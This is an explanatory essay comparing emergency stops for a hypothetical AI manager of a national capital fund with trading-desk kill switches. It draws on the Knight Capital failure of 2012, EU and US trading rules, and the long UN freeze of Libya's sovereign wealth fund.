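# Emergency stops for an AI that manages most of a country's capital, compared with stops for a trading desk

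## What would a manager of most of a country's capital do every day?

An emergency stop is any measure that suddenly ends some or all of a manager's ability to act. Financial firms keep one on their automated trading desks, where a program sends orders to buy and sell and a supervisor can cancel them all at once. The firm may lose money, but the rest of the economy goes on as before. Stopping a program that ran a public fund owning most of the country's businesses would have much wider effects. Companies would lose the vote of their largest shareholder, borrowers would lose their main lender, and citizens who lived partly on the fund's payments might have to wait for them.

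A national capital fund is a public fund that owns most of a country's productive capital on behalf of its citizens. This capital includes factories, machines, offices and software, and the fund holds it mostly as company shares. An AI fund manager is an AI system that the owners of such a fund have appointed to run it. Neither exists. The Soviet Union owned nearly all of its industry, but ministries ran it by plan, with no shares to vote and no dividends to pass on. No government is known to have handed even an ordinary public fund to an AI.

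### How far existing funds fall short

The closest existing example is a sovereign wealth fund, which a government uses to invest money it does not need immediately, both to save for the long term and to steady the economy (Schena, 2026). Norway has one of the largest. It grew out of an offshore oilfield discovered in 1969 and received its first money in 1996. Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of Norway's central bank that runs the fund, put its value at 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026 (*Current market value*). That is well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each Norwegian, by Prospect's count.

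The fund may invest only abroad, so none of this money is in Norwegian companies. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund in brief* mentions this rule alongside the early decision to use oil revenue cautiously and avoid imbalances in the economy. If someone froze the fund, no firm in Norway would lose its main shareholder. The government would have trouble paying for public spending fairly soon, because the fund finances some 25 per cent of its budget, as Shepparton News reported, but control of the country's businesses would not change.

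The fund has shares in about 7,100 companies abroad. It owns 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies on average, and it may not hold more than 10 per cent of any listed company outside real estate. If it stopped voting, other shareholders would still have more than 98 per cent of the votes at a typical company in which it invests.

The fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, says it uses AI models to help research companies, prepare for meetings with them, predict changes to stock indexes, optimise the reinvestment of dividends and generate signals for investment decisions. People run the organisation and use these models as tools. This is the closest that any of the funds and proposals described here comes to management by AI.

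### The proposals of 2026

In 2026, several people in the United States proposed public funds that, unlike Norway's, would own domestic companies. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas first published in April 2026, included a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. The fund could buy long-term assets in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open how to finance the fund, and the passage, quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, names no manager, human or AI. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

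In the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which Gardels recalls, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that companies above a certain value should give 2.5 per cent of their market value to a fund each year in shares. If the companies issued new shares for this and the fund never sold any, it would own half of each company after about 28 years. Of the industry's ideas described here, only this one could eventually produce something like a national capital fund, at least among large companies.

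By the summer of 2026, a single, smaller gift was under discussion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described very preliminary conversations about giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company would donate the shares. Altman hoped that other AI developers would do the same, though Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would, according to Tom's Hardware. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear where the shares would be held. One option was to put them in accounts belonging to American households. If those accounts also carried the voting rights, there would be no single large owner to stop.

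Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes much further. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders unveiled in June 2026 and which has not become law, would make every AI company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts issue new shares to the government until the government held half of the company. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. Congress could spend 5 per cent of that value each year, enough at the start to pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. Payouts could not require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. However, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders conceded to reporters that many AI firms make no profit yet.

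Even this would fall well short of most of a country's capital. The large technology companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Half of their shares would be worth a little over a fifth of the index. The bill would take less than that, because it would first make the companies split off their AI businesses and would tax only those.

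Under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and cast all of its votes. One of them must have experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, but the bill has no provision for an AI system to manage anything. The published accounts of OpenAI's wealth fund and of the 5 per cent gift have no such provision either. An AI fund manager is therefore an extrapolation from two separate developments: investors are giving AI more of their routine work, and politicians and AI companies are discussing large public shareholdings.

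### The manager's powers

A manager of a national capital fund would need four powers: to trade, to vote shares, to lend and reinvest, and to make payments. The fund's owners could grant or withdraw each one separately. Norway did something similar in 2025, when it paused its fund's ethical exclusions of companies but let the fund's other work continue.

The manager would buy and sell shares and other assets, which is the power it would share with an ordinary trading desk. It would send an order to the market, and once the order is matched, the fund would have to deliver the shares or the money, usually within a day or two. Most big funds trade to stay close to a target. Norway's fund follows a benchmark index set by the finance ministry, so it has to buy and sell a little whenever the index changes or new money arrives. A national capital fund would have less reason to trade than its size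 suggests, because it would already own most of what there is to own and would struggle to find buyers for a large block.

The manager would also vote its shares. Norges Bank Investment Management votes at all shareholder meetings of the roughly 7,100 companies it invests in. Each company holds at least one meeting a year, which averages about 28 per working day, though the meetings cluster in the spring. Its votes seldom decide anything alone. But a fund with 60 per cent of a company's shares would decide every question that needs a simple majority, such as who sits on the board and, in many countries, the size of the dividend. Where the law requires two-thirds or three-quarters, as it often does for mergers, the fund could block a decision but not force one through.

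An owner of that size also has a say in companies that compete with each other. Sanders's bill would forbid the commissioners from voting in any way that coordinates rivals' conduct, and would require them to publish a full record of their votes at least every quarter. An AI fund manager casting thousands of votes would presumably need similar rules, and people able to check that it followed them.

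Lending and reinvestment both involve deciding where money goes after it comes back to the fund. About a quarter of Norway's fund is in bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, and 30 per cent of that part, some 1,700 billion kroner, is lending to companies. A national capital fund might also lend to firms directly. Firms often repay a loan that falls due by taking out a new one, so much of a lender's daily work is renewing loans. Reinvestment means deciding where to put money from dividends and sales. How wide this power should be is a political choice. Under Sanders's bill, for example, the fund could not prop up a failing AI company.

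Most citizens would see the fund through its payments. In Norway the money goes into the government's budget, while Alaska's Permanent Fund, which the state built up from oil revenue, pays residents directly. According to the findings at the start of Sanders's bill, it paid $3,284 a person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Because the amount can vary this much, setting it is a separate job that takes judgement and usually involves argument, whereas a simple program can send the money.

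All four powers come with contractual duties. On an ordinary day, the fund might owe its counterparties (the other parties to its contracts) cash for shares it bought yesterday, a loan it has promised to a firm on demand, the next instalment for a half-built power station, or extra collateral on a contract whose price has moved. An emergency stop prevents the manager from meeting these obligations, but the fund is still bound by them.

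### Stopping the manager and freezing the fund

The contracts, like the shares, belong to the fund and not to whoever runs it. Stopping the manager means removing the AI from control while the fund keeps acting through someone or something else. This differs from freezing the fund, which bars it from using its assets, whoever manages it.

Norway separates the owner of its pension funds from their managers. The finance ministry is formally responsible for the money and sets the strategy, and parliament endorses the most important choices. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2021* (2021) describes how two institutions handle the day-to-day work under mandates from the ministry. Norges Bank runs the large foreign fund, and Folketrygdfondet runs the Government Pension Fund Norway. If the ministry transferred one of these mandates to another manager, the fund would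 still own the same shares and owe the same debts, and the new manager could vote the shares and pay the debts. A freeze would also leave ownership unchanged, but no manager could vote the shares or pay the debts.

In practice, the difference between stopping the manager and freezing the fund depends on whether anyone is ready to take over. Suppose the owners switch off an AI fund manager that alone knew which loans were due for renewal and held the only working access to the payment system. Legally, they have stopped only the manager, but until they find a replacement, firms and citizens will notice little difference from a freeze. A government that distrusts the AI could also make the opposite mistake, freezing the whole fund because that is the quickest order to give, when it only wanted someone else to run it.

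### An illustrative fund

No national capital fund exists, so this example uses an invented country, currency and set of figures for the fund's size and cash flows. The figures are round so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

Suppose that the shares of all the country's firms are worth 5 trillion, and that the fund holds 60 per cent of each firm, or 3 trillion. The firms pay dividends of 4 per cent a year on that value, so the fund receives 120 billion a year and pays it all to citizens in equal monthly amounts of 10 billion. The fund has also lent firms 600 billion, which they repay evenly over three years, or 200 billion a year. Ignoring interest, and with about 250 working days in a year, the manager has to renew roughly 0.8 billion of lending every working day to keep the total steady. Shares worth 20 billion change hands each day on the country's stock market, counting all buyers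 and sellers.

| Illustrative fund (all figures invented) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of all firms' shares | 5 trillion |
| The fund's holding (60%) | 3 trillion |
| Dividends to the fund (4% a year) | 120 billion a year |
| Payments to citizens | 10 billion a month |
| Loans to firms | 600 billion |
| Loans to renew | about 0.8 billion each working day |
| Share trading by everyone in the market | 20 billion a day |

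The payments to citizens would get most of the public's attention, but the lending involves more money. Each year, 200 billion in loans falls due for renewal, compared with 120 billion in payments. Loans come up for renewal every working day, while payments go out once a month, so a one-week stop might not delay any payments but would still affect about 4 billion in loans.

The figure of 20 billion a day for trading is generous, since at that rate the whole value of the market changes hands about once a year. Even so, the fund's 3 trillion of shares equals 150 days of everybody's trading. The manager could not sell enough shares to get out of trouble before an emergency stop, and nobody could do it for the fund afterwards. The fund would therefore still own 60 per cent of every firm in the country when the stop ended.

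## What does an emergency stop do to a trading desk?

An order is an offer to buy or sell, usually with a limit on the price. It waits at the exchange, and the firm that sent it can cancel it until the exchange matches it with an order from the other side. The two firms then have a contract, which traders call an execution. What the firm then holds or owes is its position.

Suppose a desk's program is trying to buy 10,000 shares at 50 each and has bought 4,000 when the supervisor triggers the stop. The exchange removes the order for the other 6,000. The firm still has to pay 200,000 for the shares it bought, and if the price then falls to 45, it has lost 20,000 on them. The program may also have sold shares that the firm did not own, which leaves a short position. The firm must then buy those shares to deliver them, however high the price has gone.

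A stop therefore cancels orders but leaves positions as they were. It can also make those positions harder to close, because the firm has to send new orders to close them. While the faulty program is off, a person or another program has to send those orders.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

In the EU, Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel some or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. This is legally termed "kill functionality". It applies on every exchange or other venue to which the firm connects, and to its clients' orders as well as its own. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which makes it possible to stop one faulty program and leave the others running.

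The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market supervisors, decided that a firm does not need one button that cancels everything. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm can combine several switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all of its orders or any part of them. If a firm does have one button at the top of a unified system, ESMA suggested gradual procedures for using it, to limit the risk of disorderly markets.

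Many firms buy their algorithms from outside suppliers. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises that a firm should be able to suspend such an algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. A public fund that hired its AI fund manager from a technology company would need at least the same power.

The United States concentrated on blocking bad orders before they reach the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's market regulator, adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take them over a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks like a mistake or a duplicate. It does not mention a kill switch.

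An American-style limit applies before the firm has a position, while kill functionality is used after a program has gone wrong. Article 12 covers only orders the firm has already sent, so if the program keeps sending new ones, somebody has to disconnect it too.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its main programs, SMARS, sent orders to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case, describes in detail how SMARS ran out of control for 45 minutes. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

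SMARS took a customer's order and split it into smaller ones. An old function in the program, Power Peg, did the same job and used a counter to stop once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter to stop it.

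The faulty code received 212 small customer orders. In trying to fill them, SMARS sent millions of orders to the market and made more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. It averaged nearly 1,500 executions a second. Knight's staff searched for the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

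Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At the morning's average pace, the account would have reached the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

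When the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Because the companies were different, the two amounts did not cancel out, and Knight had about $6.65 billion of positions to close. A quicker stop would have left far less to close, but at the same average pace, Knight would still have had positions of about $740 million after five minutes.

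Knight also had little time, because it had not arranged to borrow the shares it had sold, and under the settlement rule in the Code of Federal Regulations a seller normally had three business days to deliver. *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (The Global Treasurer, 2012) reported that the next day Knight announced it had "traded out of its entire erroneous trade position" at a loss of about $440 million. Popper (2012) put the loss at roughly $10 million for each minute of the fault.

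Who took the shares is less certain. The stock-market blog post *All Eyes On Knight Capital Group Inc. (NYSE:KCG) Now After Recent Turmoil* (2012) relayed a CNBC report that Goldman Sachs had helped Knight unwind the trades and charged it $440 million. This is weak evidence because CNBC's sources were unnamed, though the amount matches the loss Knight announced.

The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million, about 7 per cent of the positions. Knight's own orders probably increased the loss. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half the trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by over 10 per cent, so Knight would often have bought at prices it had pushed up and sold at prices it had pushed down.

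The firm only just survived. It opened its books to possible buyers (InvestmentNews, *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers*, 2012), and on 6 August it raised $400 million by issuing new shares to investors (Knight Capital, 2012). It merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called the first enforcement action under the market access rule.

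Exchanges sometimes undo executed trades. In 2013, Goldman Sachs sent out options orders priced at $1 because of a configuration error, and about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the market opening. The exchanges later cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on clear errors, according to the SEC. But the exchange decides whether to do this, so a firm that triggers its own emergency stop cannot count on it.

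### When a desk's stop is tolerable

The fault was a disaster for Knight, but the damage outside the firm was fairly small. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Stopping a desk is tolerable for outsiders when other firms keep trading, the desk's positions are small relative to the market, someone can buy them, and no company depends on the desk for votes or finance.

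We can test these conditions on the example fund described earlier, which holds shares worth 3 trillion in a market that trades 20 billion a day.

**Other firms keep trading.** Even a large broker like Knight handled only about a tenth of US share trading. Much of its business was executing trades in small companies' shares for other brokers, the Daily Maverick reported. Those brokers relied on Knight, but they could take their orders to a competitor.

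The illustrative fund would probably meet this condition too. It pays its dividends to citizens rather than using them to buy shares, so most of the daily trading would be between other investors. If the fund did a tenth of that trading, as Knight did, the others would still account for 18 billion a day. But they might not want to trade after a stop, because they would be buying small stakes in companies whose majority owner had just lost its manager. Some would surely wait to find out who was in charge.

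**The positions are small.** Whether this is true of the AI-managed fund depends on whether the position is an accident or the fund's whole holding. Suppose the AI had a fault like Knight's that lasted 45 minutes. About 2.3 billion of shares would change hands in that time, assuming a trading day of six and a half hours. If the faulty program did half of that trading, the fund would have up to 1.2 billion in unwanted positions, or 0.04 per cent of its holding. A loss of 7 per cent on these would be about 80 million, against dividends of 120 billion a year. Knight almost failed because its losses were large compared with its capital. The fund would barely be affected, and ordinary kill functionality would suit its trading well.

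Unlike Knight, the fund wants to keep its shares, so it has no need to sell its whole holding quickly. But the fund would still have to manage a majority stake in every company, whereas a desk has nothing left to manage once it has sold its positions.

**Someone can buy a trading desk's positions.** Knight could pay someone to take its positions within about a day. The fund could do the same with 1.2 billion of accidental trades, but not with 3 trillion. The country's other shareholders own only 2 trillion between them, so they would have to raise one and a half times the value of what they already own. Even with foreign buyers, a sale of that size would take years.

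**No company depends on the desk.** Knight had bought its $3.5 billion of shares by mistake and seems to have held them for about a day. No company was waiting for Knight to vote on its board or renew its loan. Companies do depend on the illustrative fund. In a board election, the remaining shareholders cannot outvote the fund or easily act in its place. If the fund stopped lending for a day, the firms whose loans fell due would have to find about 0.8 billion elsewhere or miss their repayments. After a month the total would be about 17 billion, and citizens would have missed a payment of 10 billion.

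The timing of the harm also differs. At a trading desk, most of it happens before the stop, and each minute of delay adds to the position. Once the orders stop, the firm can start to reduce what it owes. At the fund, an hour's stop would probably do very little damage, but the damage would grow each day that nobody did the manager's work. A supervisor who had learned from Knight to stop first and investigate afterwards would be right to do so with the fund's trading, but stopping its lending this way could be a serious mistake if the investigation took weeks.

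### A kill switch for the whole market

A stop at one firm may not be enough if many firms' AI systems go wrong together. In a speech on 30 June 2026, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden warned that AI agents responding in the same way to the same events could make a market panic worse. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) describes simulations that the Bank is developing with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. These could explore, among other things, whether markets need something like a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a research question and did not commit the Bank to building such a switch.

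Most of the danger is still in the future. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Breeden's observation that trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. It also reports that a survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found in October that the use of AI in autonomous trading remained limited. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee nevertheless warned in November that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify volatility and put pressure on liquidity, the ease with which firms can find cash or buyers, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

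A market-wide switch would remove the first of the conditions that made Knight's stop tolerable, because a firm with an unwanted position could not sell it until the market reopened. That may be acceptable in a meltdown, and circuit breakers already pause whole markets after sharp falls.

Breeden suggested a switch only for trading. The same speech covered AI agents that make payments for shoppers, but there Breeden discussed consent, disputes and liability. The speech did not cover an AI that votes shares or lends to companies.

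The Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which advises the Bank, brings together specialists from finance, technology and universities. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of how AI agents could act too fast for the usual methods of oversight, including kill switches. Some members also asked whether a kill switch could itself do harm, by shutting off a system and blocking payments across the financial system at the same time. They had no case to report, but an AI fund manager with a single switch for all its powers would have this weakness, because stopping its trading would also stop citizens' payments.

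## What happened when Libya's wealth fund was frozen?

In March 2011 the UN Security Council froze the foreign assets of the Libyan Investment Authority (LIA), which invests Libya's surplus oil money. The freeze is still in force more than 15 years later, which makes it the longest stop of a national fund. Knight Capital, by comparison, had closed its unwanted positions by the day after its fault. The freeze halted most of the LIA's trading and reinvestment, and because it applied to the fund itself, appointing new managers could not get around it.

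Muammar Qadhafi, then Libya's ruler, founded the Libyan Investment Authority (LIA) in 2006 with $40 billion. It had grown to about $56 billion when civil war broke out in 2011, according to International Crisis Group's *Frozen Billions* (2025). Foreign governments feared that Qadhafi would use the money to crush the uprising. The United States froze nearly $30 billion of Libyan state assets within three days of a speech in which he threatened the protesters, according to The Sentry (2026), a group that investigates corruption. Three weeks later, the UN Security Council froze the assets of the LIA and four other state bodies.

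Qadhafi's regime fell that year. By the end of December the Council had lifted its restrictions on Libya's central bank, its National Oil Corporation and the other institutions it had listed during the war, leaving only the LIA's foreign assets frozen.

### What the freeze allowed

The LIA still owned all its assets. Banks could keep holding its shares, bonds and cash, and could charge reasonable fees for "routine holding or maintenance" if their government notified the Council's sanctions committee. They could add interest and dividends to the frozen accounts, where that money was frozen too. The freeze ruled out active management, such as selling one company's shares to buy another's, or buying a new bond when an old one matured.

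This line was hard to draw in practice. In 2015 and 2016, the Council's Panel of Experts, which monitors the sanctions, thought banks could reinvest the LIA's money as long as it stayed frozen. It later took the opposite view. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2024) found that ten countries and 16 financial institutions had repeatedly failed to comply with the freeze. Several of the banks had put some of the LIA's frozen cash into time deposits, which pay interest on money left for a fixed period, and this broke the rules as the Panel now read them.

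### How the freeze cost the fund money

When a bond matures, the borrower repays the money, and a fund manager normally buys another bond with it. The LIA could not, so more and more of its portfolio turned into cash, though nobody had chosen this. Inflation then reduced what the cash could buy. After ten years of 2 per cent inflation, $100 that has earned no interest buys what $82 bought at the start.

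Nobody knows exactly how much cash there was. International Crisis Group gives a range from $20 billion, based on a 2021 Panel report, to $33 billion, based on the LIA's own assessment a year earlier. In 2024 the LIA valued the whole fund at about $70 billion and said that about $33 billion of it was frozen. On the highest estimate, practically all the frozen assets would be cash, which cannot be right because the fund also has billions in frozen shares. Libya's central bank holds another $17 billion to $20 billion of the LIA's money in foreign accounts, and LIA staff could not say whether the $33 billion included it. The Sentry puts the frozen part higher, at $40 billion to $43 billion out of about $63 billion.

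For some years, banks also charged negative interest, a fee for holding the cash. The LIA said these charges came to $33 million between 2017 and 2022 for its money at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. That is small compared with the billions in the accounts. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found that the charges had never applied to dollars or pounds and had stopped by October 2022.

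Fees did more damage. Two of the LIA's banks, HSBC and Bahrain's Bank ABC, kept charging their pre-freeze fees, although they were no longer allowed to do much of the work. The worst case the Panel found was a portfolio owned by an LIA subsidiary that was also under the freeze. The portfolio's London manager received $178.9 million in fees between 2011 and 2023, while the portfolio gained $3.3 million. The case shows how fees can consume a return, but the ban on active management did not cause it, because the manager was actively buying and selling under British licences.

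The LIA also complained that it could not sell shares in a company that was doing badly, or buy when markets rose. Its staff had to seek licences from several governments as well as the UN. The Panel confirmed that some firms did not pass on dividends and interest to the frozen accounts because they were unsure of the rules, and that some banks stopped sending the LIA regular reports. The freeze therefore blocked some things that the Council had meant to allow, and made it harder for the LIA to track its own money.

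### How large was the loss?

In 2024 the LIA asked the Council for permission to reinvest, and supported the request with estimates of what the freeze had cost. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya checked these estimates and found them badly overstated. The LIA had counted some sums twice, so its plan showed $9.76 billion in cash where the Panel could find only $5.98 billion. It had also applied high dollar rates to deposits in every currency when calculating the interest it had missed.

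The LIA's figures for its shares were misleading too. It said that its main share portfolio had fallen by 8 per cent, from $8.5 billion to $7.8 billion in September 2023, because nobody could manage it. But $8.5 billion was what the LIA had originally paid for the shares, and they had already dropped to $6.65 billion by the time of the freeze. They then rose by 18 per cent to September 2023, or 65.5 per cent with dividends included, and by 35.5 per cent to June 2024 without dividends. The Panel calculated that the LIA's frozen assets as a whole had grown by 11.93 per cent since the freeze began.

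This growth averaged less than 0.9 per cent a year over about 13 years, while most large central banks aim for inflation of about 2 per cent. The LIA was wrong to say that its frozen assets had shrunk in dollars, but their purchasing power had very probably fallen.

The size of the loss also depends on what the LIA would otherwise have done with the money. International Crisis Group calculates that a fund following the S&P 500 would have gained about 390 per cent from March 2011 to the end of 2023, and puts the possible cost of holding cash in the tens of billions of dollars. Short-term US government debt, a fairer comparison for money that a caretaker is supposed to keep safe, would have gained only about 16 per cent. That would be $3.2 billion to $5.3 billion on $20 billion to $33 billion of cash, or just under $1 billion on the Panel's $5.98 billion. Even these sums are probably too high,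 since the cash built up gradually and some of it earned interest.

The LIA might have done badly even without the freeze. It had already lost about $1.2 billion on a single deal with Goldman Sachs. The Sentry estimates that even during the freeze, the LIA was free to manage $30 billion to $33 billion, or about half of its assets, because the freeze did not cover them or the fund had obtained licences. The assessed value of these assets has not risen since 2011. For instance, the fund left a $72 million building in London empty for ten years and lost an estimated $79 million in rent. Bad management clearly accounts for some of what the LIA blamed on the freeze.

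### What the freeze protected

From 2014 Libya had two rival governments, and at one point at least four people claimed to head the LIA. Armed groups forced some of them in and out of its headquarters in Tripoli. In 2018 a militia abducted an employee for several hours. The dispute ended only in 2020, when a British court decided which claimant was the lawful chairman.

None of these people could access most of the frozen billions, no matter who controlled the building. International Crisis Group calls the freeze "a stroke of luck, in many ways", because the central bank and the National Oil Corporation faced corruption allegations after the Council unfroze them, on a scale not seen at the LIA. In *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*, Lester (2026) reports the Panel's latest finding that senior officials and figures linked to armed groups used their control over the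 oil company to enable large illicit exports. Libya's ambassador to the UN admitted to Crisis Group that the LIA's money "could have been wasted" without the freeze. Dozens of Libyans in business, politics and civil society also told the group that they did not want the Council to lift it completely.

The comparison is imperfect, since an oil company brings in new wealth every day that can be stolen. But even if the missed interest came to $5.3 billion, the highest of the figures above, the freeze only had to prevent the loss of about a sixth of the $33 billion to pay for itself. It seems plausible that it did, given that militias were choosing the fund's chairman.

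The freeze protected the money by preventing anyone from withdrawing it, which didn't require leaving the cash idle. A bank could have moved the cash into safe government debt and kept both the debt and the interest frozen, without giving any Libyan faction access. The Council accepted this argument after almost 14 years.

### Why a temporary freeze lasted

When the Council released the other institutions in December 2011, the LIA had no board, and its head was a holdover from the Qadhafi era. The Council promised in March 2012 to release it "as soon as practical". A new chairman arrived the next month and advised Libya's leaders to wait until the fund finished a full audit. Fighting broke out again in Tripoli before it could do so.

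After that, the reasons for the freeze kept changing. Council members waited for the 2014 elections, which split the country. They then cited the dispute over who ran the LIA. Once the British court had settled that, they cited corruption, the fund's poor accounts and the lack of an elected government. Each was a sensible reason for caution at the time, but none related to the danger from Qadhafi, who had died in 2011.

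Officials also had an incentive to wait, because they might take the blame if they voted to release the money and somebody stole it, but nobody takes the blame for another year of lost interest. Diplomats told International Crisis Group that Libya was a "small" file that busy missions rarely put first. Some thought they could offer Libyan politicians an end to the freeze as a reward for holding elections, though they admitted this was unlikely to work because those politicians were allegedly making far more from oil. Even the fund has stopped asking for an end to the freeze. The Libyan Investment Authority's *LIA’s Chairman Meets with UN Security Council Committee in New York* states that its current aim is low-risk reinvestment instead.

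The freeze on the LIA has no expiry date, so it lasts until somebody acts to lift it. The Council's permission to inspect ships for smuggled Libyan oil, by contrast, lapses unless the Council renews it. An emergency stop on an AI fund manager could last just as long as the freeze if it also had no expiry date. The owners might switch the AI off because of one fault, repair it, and then find that nobody wanted to sign the order to switch it back on.

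Some of the obstacles are shrinking. Pablo (2026), in *Institutional modernisation and strengthening asset protection*, reports that the LIA has prepared consolidated accounts to international standards, which Council members had demanded for years. But Libya's factions are still bargaining over who heads the LIA. UNSMIL (2026), the UN's mission in the country, describes an agreement to bring that appointment under a 2020 power-sharing deal.

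### The slow loosening

The Council has changed the rules through resolutions and through its sanctions committee's guidance notes, called implementation assistance notices. Some changes tightened the freeze. Before 2018 the LIA had been spending or reinvesting what it called "fresh money", the earnings on its frozen assets, and Notice 6 stopped this.

| Date | Measure | Main effect on the LIA |
|---|---|---|
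| 2012 | Notice 1 | Confirmed that the freeze did not cover its subsidiaries |
| 2018 | Notice 5 | Confirmed that banks could take management, legal and service fees from frozen money |
| 2018 | Notice 6 | Confirmed that earnings on frozen assets were frozen too |
| January 2025 | Resolution 2769 | Allowed reinvestment of some cash, with the committee's approval |
| April 2026 | Resolution 2819 | Simplified reinvestment and allowed a change of custodian bank |
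| July 2026 | Notice 8 | Explained how to apply for reinvestment |

The main change came with Resolution 2769, which let the LIA put its cash at Euroclear into low-risk time deposits and its cash with investment managers into bonds and similar fixed-income assets. The United Nations' *Security Council Updates Sanctions Regime on Libya* (2025) records that 14 members voted for the resolution and Russia abstained. The original sum and any earnings would remain frozen. The Council did not let the LIA trade its shares. It also refused to let the fund move $2.4 billion from Euroclear to Bank ABC, where earlier transfers had shrunk from $1.6 billion to $1.3 billion, partly because of high fees.

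Security Council Report's *Libya* (2026) explains that Resolution 2819 was mostly an attempt to make the 2025 rules workable. A bank can now renew an approved deposit without a new notification each time. The resolution, printed in full in the Dutch treaty series as Tractatenblad's *Handvest van de Verenigde Naties* (2026), also lets the LIA move frozen assets to a new custodian in the same jurisdiction if the committee considers the move unavoidable. This matters because HSBC, which holds several of the LIA's portfolios, wants to end the relationship. If a freeze lasts long enough, banks may no longer be willing to administer it.

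The European Union then had to change its own law, and the Council of the European Union did so after a decision in June 2026. Finally, on 6 July, the UN Security Council Libya Sanctions Committee issued *Implementation Assistance Notice # 8* (2026). Under the notice, the LIA can start a request, but a government has to submit it, list the amount, the accounts and the proposed investment, and explain why the risk is low. The committee must then approve the arrangement, and a government must report on it every year.

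Reinvestment under these rules has probably not begun. In May 2026, almost 16 months after the vote, the Libyan Investment Authority was still asking for help with "idle cash balances" in its *LIA Statement on the Security Council’s Issuance of the Updated Version* (2026). Its *LIA’s Welcomes The Implementation Assistance Notice #8* reports no reinvestment, describing it as something that may follow the committee's approval. The Panel's next interim report is due in December 2026, according to UNSMIL.

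Crisis Group and The Sentry have both studied the fund, and they disagree about what should come next. Crisis Group would extend low-risk reinvestment to assets other than cash and try joint management of some money with a body such as the World Bank. The Sentry opposes any further easing until the LIA is better run, because access to the money would remove its main reason to improve. That argument is strong where managers would gain discretion over the money, but weaker for simply renewing safe deposits, which gives them very little to misuse.

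### How far the comparison goes

Libya's freeze showed what happens to a fund that cannot trade or reinvest, but not what happens to an economy that depends on such a fund. The Libyan Investment Authority (LIA) was meant to invest abroad, and most Libyan firms did not rely on it for finance. In October 2011 the UN Security Council released the money the LIA held inside Libya. The state's income came mainly from oil, which makes up 97 per cent of exports, so the freeze did not stop public salaries. The foreign companies in which the LIA held shares had other shareholders who could vote and could borrow from other lenders.

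This also explains why the LIA's shares could grow in value with nobody managing them. Other people ran those companies, and other shareholders oversaw them. A national capital fund that owned 60 per cent of every firm could not count on that, so the fact that the LIA's shares did well is weak evidence that a majority holding would do well without active management.

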